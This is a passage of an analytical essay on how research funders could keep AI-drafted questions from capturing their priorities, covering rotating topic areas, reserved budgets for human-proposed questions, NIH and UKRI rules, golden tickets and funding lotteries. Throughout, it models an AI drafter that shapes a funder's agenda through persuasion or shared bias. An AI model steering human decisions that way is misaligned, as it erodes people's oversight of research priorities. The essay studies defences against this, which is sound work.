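Merging questions also changes how many people appear to have raised a concern. Thirty submissions about one problem carry more weight as a single question than as three questions with ten submissions each. The organisers of an exercise on dementia shortened their list by dropping questions that only one or two people had raised, after a charity's helpline staff had checked for any that mattered to marginalised groups. If hundreds of respondents had used a chatbot that kept suggesting the same few topics, rare concerns would have seemed even rarer.

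A false result in the evidence check is harder to spot, because it removes a question without anyone voting against it. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds that the people who synthesise evidence remain ultimately responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI. For a priority list, that should mean a named person has read the review that supposedly settles a question before the question comes off the list.

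There is still a strong practical case for using AI. The guidebook suggests 20 to 30 days of an information specialist's time. Thirty eight-hour days would allow about one minute to sort, merge and check each of the 14,398 submissions on bipolar disorder, so an exercise of that size needs far more time or some help. According to Academica's *Can AI identify crucial health-related research questions?*, the researchers John Garry, Mark Tomlinson and Maria Lohan think AI could make priority-setting more efficient and widen its scope. They also warn that it could make the method less transparent and alienate the people whose views the exercise is meant to collect.

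### A list that AI tools summarised

A summit in North Carolina in September 2025 used several AI tools this way. *Human Interactions with Artificial Intelligences* (Southwell, Rainie and colleagues, 2026) describes how RTI International, a research institute, and Elon University brought together nearly 500 people, online and in person, to develop research questions about the role of humans as AI spreads. Only the 178 who attended in person were invited to join the 23 discussion groups. Experienced moderators led the discussions, and each group entered its answers in a shared form.

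Three analysts then had about 30 minutes to prepare a summary for the room. One used an RTI tool for coding survey answers, another prompted RTI's in-house version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the third read all the submitted answers without AI, so could check the AI-generated themes against what the groups had written. But three groups had submitted late, and nobody noticed that their answers were missing. Some participants complained that the summary had failed to capture their discussions, and Southwell and colleagues think the missing groups probably explain why. The analysts could have caught the error by counting the groups, but not by reading the other 20 groups' answers more closely.

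Four teams of volunteers from the summit later produced final lists from the same file of 23 groups' answers. The lists shared broad themes such as fair access and human oversight, but differed considerably in detail. On health, the team using RTI's own tools and the team using mainly Claude and Microsoft's Copilot both asked about environmental harm from AI. Neither the team that relied on GPT-5 nor the one that relied on ChatGPT mentioned the environment under any topic. For health, the ChatGPT team proposed studying whether AI scheduling tools change how many patients complete a referral. A funder could build quite different programmes from these lists and truthfully say each was based on the same discussions.

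The choice of AI tool can't explain all of this, because the teams also differed in their members, instructions and aims. The GPT-5 team wrote a scoring scheme with seven criteria, including clarity and feasibility, and had the model score each question from 1 to 5 on each. The two highest-scoring questions under each topic made the list. The team says that people should check such scores in future, and that its scheme may favour questions that are easy to measure. The ChatGPT team simplified some requests because the model kept stalling on complex ones, so a technical limit may have influenced the agenda. On the fourth team, where each analyst took one topic, one analyst liked Copilot because it had adapted to the analyst's style and way of thinking. This saves effort but could also make the summary repeat what the analyst already believed.

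Southwell and colleagues conclude that human judgment was valuable at multiple stages, whichever tool a team used. That is plausible, but the analysts were assessing their own work, and they published no list made entirely by AI for comparison. They also report no vote by the participants on the final questions. The second survey in the James Lind Alliance method would have helped, because it lets a wider group pass over a merged question that no longer reflects what people care about.

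### Human-written lists in alignment research

Published lists in AI alignment come from much smaller groups. For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team each described open problems they thought important, and the team sorted these into categories such as measuring what models can do, understanding how they reach their answers and controlling systems that might be trying to cause harm. The entries vary in how specific they are. One, on anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model's internal processing looks unusual, includes a suggestion to compare a strong model with a weak one to find inputs that only the strong one understands.

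Anthropic says the list is neither comprehensive nor a plan of its own work, and that it lacks the capacity to pursue many of the directions itself. No money or compute depends on the list, so it is a priority list only in a loose sense. Medical lists have a similar weakness, since a top ten doesn't oblige any funder to pay for the research. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) noted in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* that few studies had examined how organisers plan for what comes next. The invented funder's list would guard against capture only if each area came with a fixed number of slots.

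The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more detail in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a programme that funds alignment research. *Cognitive Science*, one area of the agenda, covers the limits of human supervision. It gives a summary of each problem, the reasons it matters and more specific subproblems, and suggests reading for the first two problems. Systematic human error has eight subproblems, including whether people judge AI outputs better if they can discuss them first, and whether people given AI assistance tend to ignore it or follow it slavishly. A section on testing oversight methods with human participants separates established subproblems from a new one on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

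Extra detail like this leaves an AI agent less freedom to interpret an entry, which matters because a sentence or two about the area can change what an agent proposes. It also makes the list go out of date sooner. An area called "human supervision of AI" might stay useful for a decade, but someone could settle the question about discussion next year.

### Rotating topics, authors or both

A funder can replace the topics on its list, the people who write it, or both. If the same people choose new topics, the list may still reflect their old interests. New people may renew the topics they inherit. Replacing both gives an outsider's view the best chance but loses the most knowledge. A fixed end date matters in each case, because if an area ends only when someone decides it has failed, those who benefit from it can always ask for another year.

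The best-known precedent for rotating the people who set priorities is DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its programme managers choose topics and projects with wide freedom and usually leave after three to five years. The history of its computing office suggests that a long project can survive such turnover. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office from 1962 to 1964, championed interactive computing and imagined a network of distant computers. His successor, Ivan Sutherland, stayed for about two years. Robert Taylor then started the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and its first computers exchanged data in 1969. But these men came from the same small community of researchers and shared many of Licklider's aims, so the office's outlook changed little. That continuity helped the network, but rotation among such like-minded people would be a poor defence against capture.

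A later change of leadership had the opposite effect. DARPA had promoted AI since 1983 through a large programme called Strategic Computing, but when Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987, he cut AI funding sharply. The decision may have been sound, because expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to specialist problems, had disappointed many users by then. But laboratories that had built teams around the programme had to look for other money.

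DARPA uses fixed terms for its managers mainly to bring in new ideas and a sense of urgency. Its successes don't show that fixed terms improve research, because the agency also gives managers large budgets and lets them fund projects without conventional peer review, and there is no otherwise identical agency with permanent managers to compare it with. No one has tested whether fixed terms would also keep a persuasive drafter from gaining control.

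Loss of expertise could even help such a drafter. An experienced author may remember that a similar proposal failed six years ago, but a newcomer has to ask, and will probably ask the AI system that holds the records. If the people change every few years and the system stays, it will have been involved longer than any of them. Critics of term limits for legislators make the same argument about permanent staff and lobbyists. Overlapping terms and written handovers would reduce this dependence, though the new authors would then make less of a fresh start.

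Rotation also discourages long studies. A study that needs eight years of data cannot finish inside an area that lasts five, so applicants will propose something quicker. The funder could promise to support every project to its end, but then a new area starts slowly. Suppose that an area has 20 slots, projects last three years, and about a third of them end at the changeover and another third each year after that. The new area then gets about 7 slots in its first year, 13 in its second and all 20 from its third. Over a five-year term, the previous area's projects take up about a fifth of the new area's capacity.

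### Replacing one area at a time

Suppose the invented funder now has five broad areas with 20 slots each, and every area lasts five years. It could replace one area a year or all five every fifth year. Both schedules replace the same number of areas over time. Suppose also that each revision has a 0.2 probability of being captured, and that a captured revision affects every area it replaces.

The expected captured share is 20% under either schedule, but the risk takes a different form. Under the yearly schedule, the five current areas come from five separate revisions. If these are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are captured is

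10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

When the funder replaces all five areas at once, one captured revision takes the whole portfolio, so the chance is 20%.

| | One area a year | All five every fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected captured share | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one captured area | 67% | 20% |
| Chance of three or more captured areas | 5.8% | 20% |
| Chance of five captured areas | 0.03% | 20% |

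Staggering makes it much more likely that some area is captured, but much less likely that most of the portfolio is. That trade is good if people can recover from losing one area, but bad if the capture of a single area could do irreversible harm. People probably can recover, since they still have other areas to compare the lost one with and another revision due within a year. Staggering also helps only if most revisions escape capture. If each revision had a 60% chance of capture, the chance of losing most of the portfolio would be 68% under the yearly schedule and 60% under the other schedule.

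Yearly revisions take more work, too. By the guidebook's estimates, the adviser, coordinator and information specialist together spend at least 82 to 196 working days on one list. The 160 hours in the earlier table, or 20 working days, would be enough for a much simpler exercise. Because the full method takes 12 to 18 months, a funder that used it every year would have to start each revision before finishing the last. A shorter survey and a smaller workshop would be more realistic for a single area.

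The 5.8% figure assumes that each area's risk of capture is independent, which would not hold if one AI model drafted several areas. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of a bias strong enough to capture every area it drafts, while people draft the other areas independently with the same 20% risk for each. If the model drafts two of the five current areas, the chance of losing most of the portfolio rises from 5.8% to 10.4%. If it drafts three, the chance is 20%, because the model's bias would capture a majority by itself and the two areas drafted by people are too few to form one. The yearly schedule then protects the majority no better than replacing everything at once.

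A funder could therefore limit any one model to two of the five areas, and count merging and summarising as drafting. If the funder then switched to another supplier's model with the same bias, it would meet the limit but the drafts still wouldn't be independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect models with similar training data to make similar errors, so the funder should treat such models as one drafter unless tests show that their errors differ.

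## Reserving a budget for questions people propose

A priority list limits how much each area receives, but AI drafters could still write every question in an area. A reserved budget keeps part of the money and compute for questions that come from people. Public funders already divide money by who chooses the topic. In *How we make decisions*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder, separates applicant-led funding, where researchers propose their own topics, from targeted funding, where the funder sets the theme. UKRI can easily enforce that division because it knows whether it set a theme. Separating people's ideas from AI systems' ideas is much harder, because often only the applicant knows where an idea came from.

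### How many slots a reserve adds

A reserve can be a floor or a separate competition. With a floor, the hypothetical funder's committee first picks the best 100 proposals from all sources. If fewer than 30 came from people, the committee replaces the lowest-ranked AI winners with the best human runners-up until there are 30. If people would have won 20 slots anyway, a floor of 30 adds at most 10. In a separate competition, only people's proposals compete for the 30 reserved slots, and the losers can then compete with the AI proposals for the other 70.

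The table shows roughly how many slots people's ideas would win under each design. As before, people send 200 proposals and the committee has no preference between human and AI ideas.

| AI proposals | No reserve | Floor of 30 | Separate competition for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| 800 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 30 | 36 |

A floor has no effect unless people's proposals would otherwise win fewer slots than the minimum it guarantees. A separate competition gives people extra slots even when they don't need them, but the committee compares their proposals only with one another, so a technician's rough idea doesn't have to look as finished as an AI draft.

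No one has established how large a reserve should be. The number of good human questions sets an upper limit. If only 25 of the 200 deserve funding, a reserve of 30 will fund five poor ones. A reserve of two or three slots couldn't cover the funder's areas. A reasonable starting point is the share that people's questions receive today, because reserving that share displaces nothing at first and would keep it from falling later.

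A project should be eligible only if a person proposed its question, but AI agents could run all the experiments. The funder also has to decide which people may apply. If only senior staff can, the reserve will mostly reflect their interests. Opening it to junior researchers, technicians and outsiders would bring in more varied questions, but also more proposals to check.

### Unspent slots and computing time

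Suppose only 22 human proposals reach the funder's minimum standard, leaving eight reserved slots empty. If those slots go back to the open competition, AI proposals will probably win most of them, which gives any committee member who prefers AI-drafted work a reason to judge people's proposals harshly. The funder could instead carry the money over to the next year, or spend some of it to give people time to develop questions. A limit on how much can be carried over would stop the money from building up unused.

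Computing time is harder to carry over, since an hour on an idle chip is lost. The funder could lend unused time to other projects and return the same amount to the reserve later. The return date needs to be fixed, because other work quickly fills spare capacity, as it did at OpenAI when the company restricted its Astra model.

Reserving money alone does little where experiments are the bottleneck. Suppose each of the 30 human-proposed projects submits one computing job a day, while agents on each of the other 70 projects work around the clock and submit 20. If all the jobs are the same size and a shared queue treats them equally, the human-proposed projects get 30 of every 1,430 jobs, or about 2% of the compute. They hold 30% of the grants but could wait months for results. The reserve should therefore include a specified amount of time on suitable chips, available at specified times. It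 should also include a share of any scarce engineers or laboratory equipment the projects need.

### The incentive to mislabel

A reserve gives people an incentive to claim AI-drafted questions as their own. In the year with 1,800 AI proposals, doing so would roughly quadruple a question's chance of winning, from under 4% in the open competition to 15% in the separate competition for human proposals (30 slots for 200 entries).

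Suppose that applicants do this with 300 of the AI proposals, or one in six. The eligible pool then has 500 entries, 60% of them AI-drafted. If the committee can't tell them apart, only about 12 of the 30 winning questions will be human-proposed. With a floor, people win only those 12 slots, compared with 10 if there were no reserve. With a separate competition, they also win about seven slots in the open round, for a total of 19. The funder's records would overstate both totals, showing 30 with a floor and about 47 with a separate competition, where mislabelled proposals can also win open slots.

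The funder also needs a definition that applicants can follow. A plant pathologist who notices less rust where two wheat varieties grow together, and asks why, has proposed a question, even if software searches the literature and writes the application. A pathologist who asks a chatbot for fifty questions about rust and submits the best one has chosen a question that the chatbot proposed. Many cases fall in between, such as when a pathologist suspects that planting patterns matter and a chatbot suggests comparing mixed and unmixed fields. One workable rule is that a person must supply both the thing to be explained or compared and the reason for expecting the answer to matter. That rule would exclude the last proposal, though some reviewers would surely disagree.

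### What NIH and UKRI require

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has one of the strictest rules on AI-written proposals. Under a policy announced in July 2025, it will not treat applications that are "substantially developed by AI", or that contain sections developed that way, as applicants' original ideas (NIH, 2025). It also limits each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications a year. The policy took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. NIH had found evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, although few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year.

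NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) still allows applicants to use AI for limited help that reduces paperwork. But if NIH detects AI-developed content after making an award, it may refer the case to the government's Office of Research Integrity, refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

The limit has gaps that matter for a reserve. *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), the University of Maryland, Baltimore's guidance to its researchers, explains that an application counts only towards the totals of its named principal investigators, who can also be co-investigators on any number of others. Ten eligible colleagues could therefore together lead 60 applications a year. A similar limit at the invented funder would stop one person from submitting 300 disguised AI proposals, but 50 people could still submit six each.

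NIH has largely kept the policy. Its August correction (NIH, 2025) only repaired web addresses. In May 2026, NIH (2026) repeated both rules and advised applicants to describe clearly how they had used AI tools, and the Office of Research Integrity was preparing further guidance. R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports that in June NIH also proposed capping the research project grants one investigator can hold at two to four. The cap would spread money among more people but wouldn't show where their ideas came from. The limit on applications hasn't ended the pressure on reviewers, since NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) describes an "unprecedented number" of applications in September, without attributing it to AI.

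UKRI takes nearly the opposite approach to ideas. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* asks applicants to be open about substantial uses of AI, such as help with generating ideas or developing hypotheses. Applicants may not have AI generate an application, or a section of one, without human involvement. But a declaration does not affect the assessment, and reviewers may not consider AI use or even speculate about it. UKRI therefore asks for the information a reserve depends on, the origin of the idea, but deliberately does not use it. This is sensible for UKRI's purposes, since applicants have little reason to hide AI use that can't hurt their applications.

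In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October. One is in-person verification, such as interviews, which UKRI plans to use for "higher-risk awards where additional assurances are required". The announcement doesn't define higher risk or say what an interview must establish. Other changes include having staff reject weak applications before review and testing AI-assisted assessment on past applications. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* adds that some of the eight measures are already in use, others still need trials, and none will suit every funding call. UKRI also promises to keep human judgment central to its funding decisions, which protects people's role in choosing proposals but not in thinking of them.

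### Checking where an idea came from

Disclosure is the cheapest check. A signed statement records what an applicant claims and gives the funder grounds for a penalty if the claim is false. But a dishonest applicant can sign a false one, and an honest applicant may forget that a phrase in last month's chat with an AI system started the line of thought. Disclosure worked as a neutral record at UKRI because it had no consequences, but in a reserve it would decide who was eligible. The funder could at least have a separate official judge eligibility, so that the reviewers who judge quality never see the statement.

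Interviews can show whether applicants understand their questions, but may not show who came up with them. A panel can ask which observation prompted the idea, which alternatives the applicant rejected and what result would change the applicant's mind. Someone who had spent a weekend studying an AI-drafted question could answer all of this well, and the AI system could supply a plausible history of the idea to rehearse. UKRI's ban on AI during interviews prevents live prompting but not this preparation. Interviews are still useful because a person who can explain and defend a question can also take responsibility for it. Half-hour interviews of 60 shortlisted applicants by three panel members would take 90 person-hours.

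Dated notes give stronger evidence about timing. A notebook, an email to a colleague or a document's edit history can show that someone had an idea in March, before the funder's AI drafters produced a similar one in June. These records can't rule out that the person copied the idea from a chatbot. A company that keeps records of its employees' sessions with AI systems could search them for the question, although this would miss private accounts and many employees would object to the surveillance. Requiring notes also favours people who document everything over those who have their best ideas in conversation.

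Text detection looks for signs that software wrote the words. NIH says it uses the latest technology for this, but its notice gives no error rates. Even an accurate detector would not show whether a person or an AI system had the idea, because applicants can write up an AI system's idea themselves or ask software to write up their own. Plagiarism checks have a similar weakness. In a 2023 article quoted in the University of New England's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, NIH staff described running AI-generated text through a well-known online tool, which found no plagiarism.

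A detector could even reduce the number of slots that go to people's own ideas. Suppose it flags 80% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 10% of human-written text. Suppose also that 100 of the 200 people with their own ideas used AI to write their proposals, while the 300 applicants with AI-drafted questions rewrote them by hand. The detector would remove 90 human ideas and only 30 AI ones. Human ideas would fall from 40% to 29% of the eligible pool and win about nine of the 30 slots, down from 12. These error rates are invented, but the result depends mainly on who has a reason to rewrite their text, and applicants who are hiding AI's role have the most reason to do so.

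Penalties can only partly make up for weak checks. If the funder catches one in ten false claims among the winners and takes back their slots, it needs an additional penalty worth more than nine slots to make cheating unprofitable. A long ban from funding might be enough, but the funder would need strong evidence of an idea's source before imposing one, and such evidence is rare.

The funder could get better evidence by inviting applicants to a meeting, announcing a topic on arrival and asking them to write questions that day without computers. Applicants couldn't have AI draft questions on the topic beforehand, though they could still bring general ideas picked up from chatbots. This method would reward quick thinkers and exclude questions that take months of reading, so it would suit only part of the reserve.

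The funder could also test the question instead of its author, by having several AI models generate many questions about the same area and checking whether the submitted one is among them. An obvious AI suggestion would probably turn up again, as several did in Fujimura's repeated runs. A match wouldn't prove that the applicant had cheated, since people also think of obvious questions. But if the funder wants ideas that AI models don't suggest, a matching question adds little, whoever thought of it. An applicant could still get past the test with unusual prompts, and deciding which questions match takes judgment.

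### Reserving human judgment with golden tickets

A funder that can't verify authorship could reserve some slots for proposals chosen by individual human reviewers. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund one proposal even if the rest of the panel would reject it. The proposal may come from anyone, so no one has to prove where it came from.

The best-established example is Denmark's Villum Foundation, which has used such tickets since 2017 and calls them decisive votes. Under the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members independently rate each anonymous proposal, and each of the panel's 21 members can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, though it can still disqualify applicants after checking their CVs. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, the votes are meant to increase diversity and respect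 "the uniqueness of outliers". The US National Science Foundation has also proposed trials of such tickets.

The usual argument for golden tickets is that averaging scores hurts unusual ideas. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders that rely on a simple average are less likely to support them. *Wildcard in the review panel* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, suggests that tickets could also help interdisciplinary projects and applicants from disadvantaged groups.

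In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested whether a single enthusiastic reviewer's score identifies work that the panel average misses. Few funders publish scores and later outcomes for rejected proposals, so Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The main sample had 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the scoring scale was different. Wang simulated several rules for rescuing papers. Each rule ranked a year's rejected papers and took the top ones, up to 10% of the number accepted that year.

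To imitate a golden ticket, Wang measured the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, then adjusted it for the panel's average score and the number of reviewers. A large gap meant one reviewer liked the paper much more than the others did. The runners-up rule took the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Wang also tested the highest single score, the variance of the scores (a measure of disagreement in either direction) and a lottery among the rejected papers. Wang measured outcomes by each paper's citation percentile among papers submitted in the same year, counting two years of citations.

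| Rule for rescuing rejected papers | Average gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score (runners-up) | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The runners-up beat the simulated golden tickets by 7.75 percentile points, with an interval of 4.35 to 11.09. The tickets did about as well as the lottery, within a five-point margin that Wang set after seeing preliminary results. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score. In each pair, at least one reviewer had scored one paper above the estimated bar for acceptance, and no reviewer had scored the other above it. Wang found almost no difference in citations between the two groups.

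These results are fairly strong evidence against using one high score as a sign of hidden quality, at least for citations to machine-learning papers. They are weaker evidence against real golden tickets. No reviewer in the study had to choose where to use a ticket, and one who did might know something that the scores don't capture. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Average citations are also a poor guide to rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason funders give for trying tickets.

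A funder worried about AI control has another reason to use tickets, which citations don't measure. If AI drafters learn what panels like, their proposals will get high average scores, and most of the runners-up will be AI proposals too. A ticket lets one person choose a proposal that doesn't fit this pattern. The loss in citations may be modest. If Wang's difference carried over to the invented funder, using ten tickets instead of funding ten runners-up would lower the average citation percentile of its 100 projects by about 0.8 points.

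Tickets also make it easier for an AI drafter to win by persuasion, because it needs to convince only one person. Suppose a polished but poor proposal has an independent 5% chance of convincing each of the committee's ten members. It has a 40% chance of convincing at least one and about three chances in a million of convincing a majority. With 1,800 AI proposals in the pool, some such proposals would probably get tickets, but they could take at most ten slots because each member has only one ticket.

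Reviewers could also ask an AI system where to use their tickets. NIH prohibits peer reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques, and UKRI lets them use it only to polish their language. Both rules are hard to enforce, but watching ten committee members is easier than watching hundreds of applicants. But even an independent reviewer can only choose from the proposals submitted, so tickets can't replace a reserve if the AI systems drafting those proposals have left out important questions.

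### Weaker questions and independent ideas

The main objection to a reserve is that it funds weaker questions when better ones are available. With a floor, the loss is limited to the difference in quality between the AI proposals that lose their slots and the human runners-up that replace them. Past funding suggests that differences near the cut-off can be small. Wang cites a natural experiment at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which used economic stimulus money to fund 165 grants that it would otherwise have rejected because of their rank. Researchers later compared them with 458 grants above the line and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. The study doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, and people wrote all the proposals. If AI systems became much better at proposing questions, the difference could be far larger.

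A rough calculation shows what the reserve would have to achieve. Suppose that an AI-drafted project produces one unit of value when nothing is wrong with the AI pool, and a human-proposed runner-up produces 0.8. Replacing ten AI projects with runners-up then lowers the funder's output by two units a year, or 2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI drafters share an error that makes all their projects worthless, and that people don't make the same error. An AI project's expected value falls to 0.9, and the replacement lowers expected output by only one unit.

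The human-proposed projects might also expose the error. If they did so early enough to save half the value of the 70 remaining AI projects, the funder would gain 35 units. The ten additional human projects would break even if they raised the chance of such a discovery by about 29 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from ten projects on assorted topics, but it is more plausible if some test assumptions that many of the AI projects share. If the human-proposed projects were worth 0.9 units each, the reserve would break even without exposing anything. Chen and colleagues found that, on tasks with a benchmark, agents starting from human ideas scored about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so the difference in quality may be small.

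The calculation also assumes that people don't share the AI drafters' errors. Thirty researchers who refine their ideas with the same chatbot may share many of those errors, and thirty who trained in the same laboratory may have other errors in common. An AI model trained on unusual data could be more independent than either group. Since human authorship makes independence likely but doesn't guarantee it, a funder should seek it directly by drawing applicants from different fields and institutions.

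A funder might keep a reserve even if its questions are slightly worse, because people who never get to pursue their own questions may lose the ability to think of good ones. The funder would then have nobody to turn to if it stopped trusting its AI drafters. But a reserve can do harm if the committee treats it as the human part of the budget and stops reading the other 70 proposals carefully.

The invented funder could reserve 20 of its 30 protected slots for human-proposed questions and give each of its ten committee members a ticket for one of the rest. False claims of authorship could then undermine the 20 slots but not the tickets, while a very persuasive AI proposal could win a ticket without taking any of the 20. The funder would have to keep its full ranking to compare the proposals chosen with tickets to the runners-up. This may become difficult at NIH. Mondaq's *End Of The Score*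 (2026) reports that NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace the final scores its staff see with three broad categories.

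## What research-funding lotteries do and what they have shown

A partial lottery settles close funding decisions by chance, whereas a golden ticket lets one reviewer settle them. Funders in at least six countries have used partial lotteries since 2013, mostly for small grants, junior fellowships or unusually speculative ideas.

### Why funders began to draw lots

The main reason for using lotteries to fund research is that reviewers disagree about which proposals deserve money. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish study in which two expert panels assessed the same proposals. The panels' agreement had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 means that two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. Averaging the external reviewers' scores gave the same kappa, so the panels'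 discussions had not made the results more consistent.

Suppose that two panels each fund 20% of proposals, and that their yes-or-no decisions also have a kappa of 0.23. A proposal funded by one panel would have about a 38% chance of being funded by the other, compared with 20% if the panels' decisions were unrelated. Most proposals that one panel funded would therefore be rejected by the other. Adding reviewers makes the scores more reliable, but only slowly. Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences in average scores reliably.

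Reviewers do agree about many proposals, though, mostly about which to reject. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives Australian figures on how much funding depends on which reviewers a proposal gets. About 9% of proposals always won funding, 29% sometimes did and 61% never did, so about three-quarters of the proposals with any chance of success depended on luck. These figures support a lottery among the proposals that were sometimes funded, but not among all proposals.

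Cost is another reason. Suppose one applicant in five wins, and each application takes three days to write and one day to review. Each grant then takes 20 working days, or £8,000 at £400 a day. That might be acceptable for a large grant, but the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science, gives small research grants of at most £10,000. Harford (2023) points out in *Sometimes a random solution is best* that a thorough evaluation might cost nearly as much as the grant. With a lottery, reviewers only have to decide whether a proposal is good enough, which should take less time than deciding whether it is the 100th or the 101st best.

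Prejudice can also affect close decisions. A reviewer who can't separate two proposals on merit may favour the better-known university without noticing. Heyard and colleagues report that bias against innovative and risky proposals is well documented, and cite an analysis of one Australian grant programme in which more interdisciplinary proposals had lower success rates. A fair draw doesn't favour famous names or safe topics, but reviewers still decide which proposals enter it.

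### From a journalist's suggestion to public draws

Societies already use lotteries to allocate important things. Barnett's examples include places on medical degrees in Sweden and the Netherlands, and military conscription in the United States and Australia. Daniel Greenberg, a science journalist, suggested awarding research grants by lottery in *The Lancet* in 1998. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, quotes the view that a funder should stop dodging the fact that chance plays a big part and "sanctify chance" instead.

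The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 2014 that random choice would serve science better than peer review, because reviewers judge by the views of their own time and so tend to reject the rare work that overturns those views. Another philosopher, Shahar Avin, tested a similar idea with computer simulations in which the value of a topic changed as scientists explored it. When reviewers could judge projects only by what was already known, adding chance to the selection often produced better results. Such simulations depend heavily on how quickly topics change in value and how far ahead reviewers can see, and nobody has measured either for real fields.

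In 2016 the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a compromise, the modified lottery, in which reviewers would identify the excellent proposals and funders would then draw as many of them at random as the budget allowed. They described the existing system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already been drawing lots since 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany followed, and then the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019.

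The philosophers and the funders wanted lotteries for somewhat different reasons. Gillies wanted chance because reviewers may be systematically wrong about the most important ideas. If they are, a threshold set by the same reviewers will keep those ideas out. Most funders wanted a fair and cheap way to choose among proposals that their reviewers already liked. Barnett mentions the biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose plan to use messenger RNA as a medicine once looked outlandish. A lottery would have helped her only if reviewers had first judged the plan good enough to enter.

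### Four ways to run a draw

The simplest design is a threshold draw, in which every proposal that meets the minimum standard has the same chance of being funded. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that the New Zealand council and the British Academy use this design.

In a tie-break draw, reviewers rank the proposals and the funder pays for them from the top down. When it reaches a group of equally good proposals and can't afford them all, it chooses among them by lottery. The Swiss foundation began with a lottery of roughly this kind for fellowships that send junior researchers abroad. Two referees score each application from 1 to 6, and the scores determine whether it is funded, discussed or rejected. A panel then scores the applications up for discussion and agrees on a funding line, using a lottery for some of them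 if it wants. In the February 2020 call, 181 applications went to five panels, which discussed 79 of them and had money for 32 of those.

A tie-break draw depends on what counts as a tie. Averages of 4.6 and 4.5 are not equal, but the difference may only mean that one proposal met a stricter reviewer. Heyard and colleagues devised a method, now known as the Swiss method, to deal with this. A statistical model treats each score as a mixture of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and random error. From all the scores it estimates the probability that any given proposal is better than any other. The expected rank of proposal i is

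ERᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(proposal k is at least as good as proposal i),

where the sum runs over all the other proposals k.

For example, a funder might have three proposals, A, B and C, and two grants to give. The model gives B a 20% chance of being better than A, C a 10% chance of being better than A, and C a 40% chance of being better than B. A's expected rank is 1 plus the chances that B and C are better than it, or 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. B's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. Because there are two grants, the provisional funding line falls at the second-best expected rank, B's 2.2. The model also produces a 50% credible interval for each proposal, a range with an even chance of containing its true rank. If the intervals for B and C include the line and A's does not, the funder pays for A and draws lots between B and C. If only B's interval includes the line, no draw is needed.

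Intervals wider than 50% would overlap the funding line more often, so chance would decide more grants. Heyard and colleagues call 50% a political choice, made to keep the group in the lottery small.

The fourth design puts the draw before full review. Applicants submit short outlines, the funder picks some outlines at random, and only the applicants who wrote those submit full proposals for reviewers to judge. This saves the most work because applicants write fewer full proposals and reviewers read fewer.

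The table applies all four designs to the invented funder, which has 100 slots and receives 400 proposals in this example. The sizes of the draws are also invented. The last column assumes that a full ranking by reviewers would be exactly right, so it gives the largest loss that chance could cause.

| Design | Proposals reviewed in full | Slots filled without a draw | Draw | How many of the best 100 win, on average |
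|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold draw | 400 | 0 | 240 proposals for 100 slots | 42 |
| Tie-break draw | 400 | 95 | 10 proposals for 5 slots | 97.5 |
| Swiss method | 400 | 90 | 25 proposals for 10 slots | 94 |
| Draw before review | 150 | 0 | 400 outlines for 150 places in the review | 37.5 |

If the ranking were pure noise, each design would fund about 25 of the best 100. Real reviewing falls between these extremes. A funder that trusts its reviewers to tell excellent proposals from good ones loses a good deal by using a threshold draw, while one that trusts them only to spot bad proposals loses much less. A draw before review makes sense mainly where writing and reviewing full proposals would use up much of the money.

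### When a weaker proposal beats a stronger one

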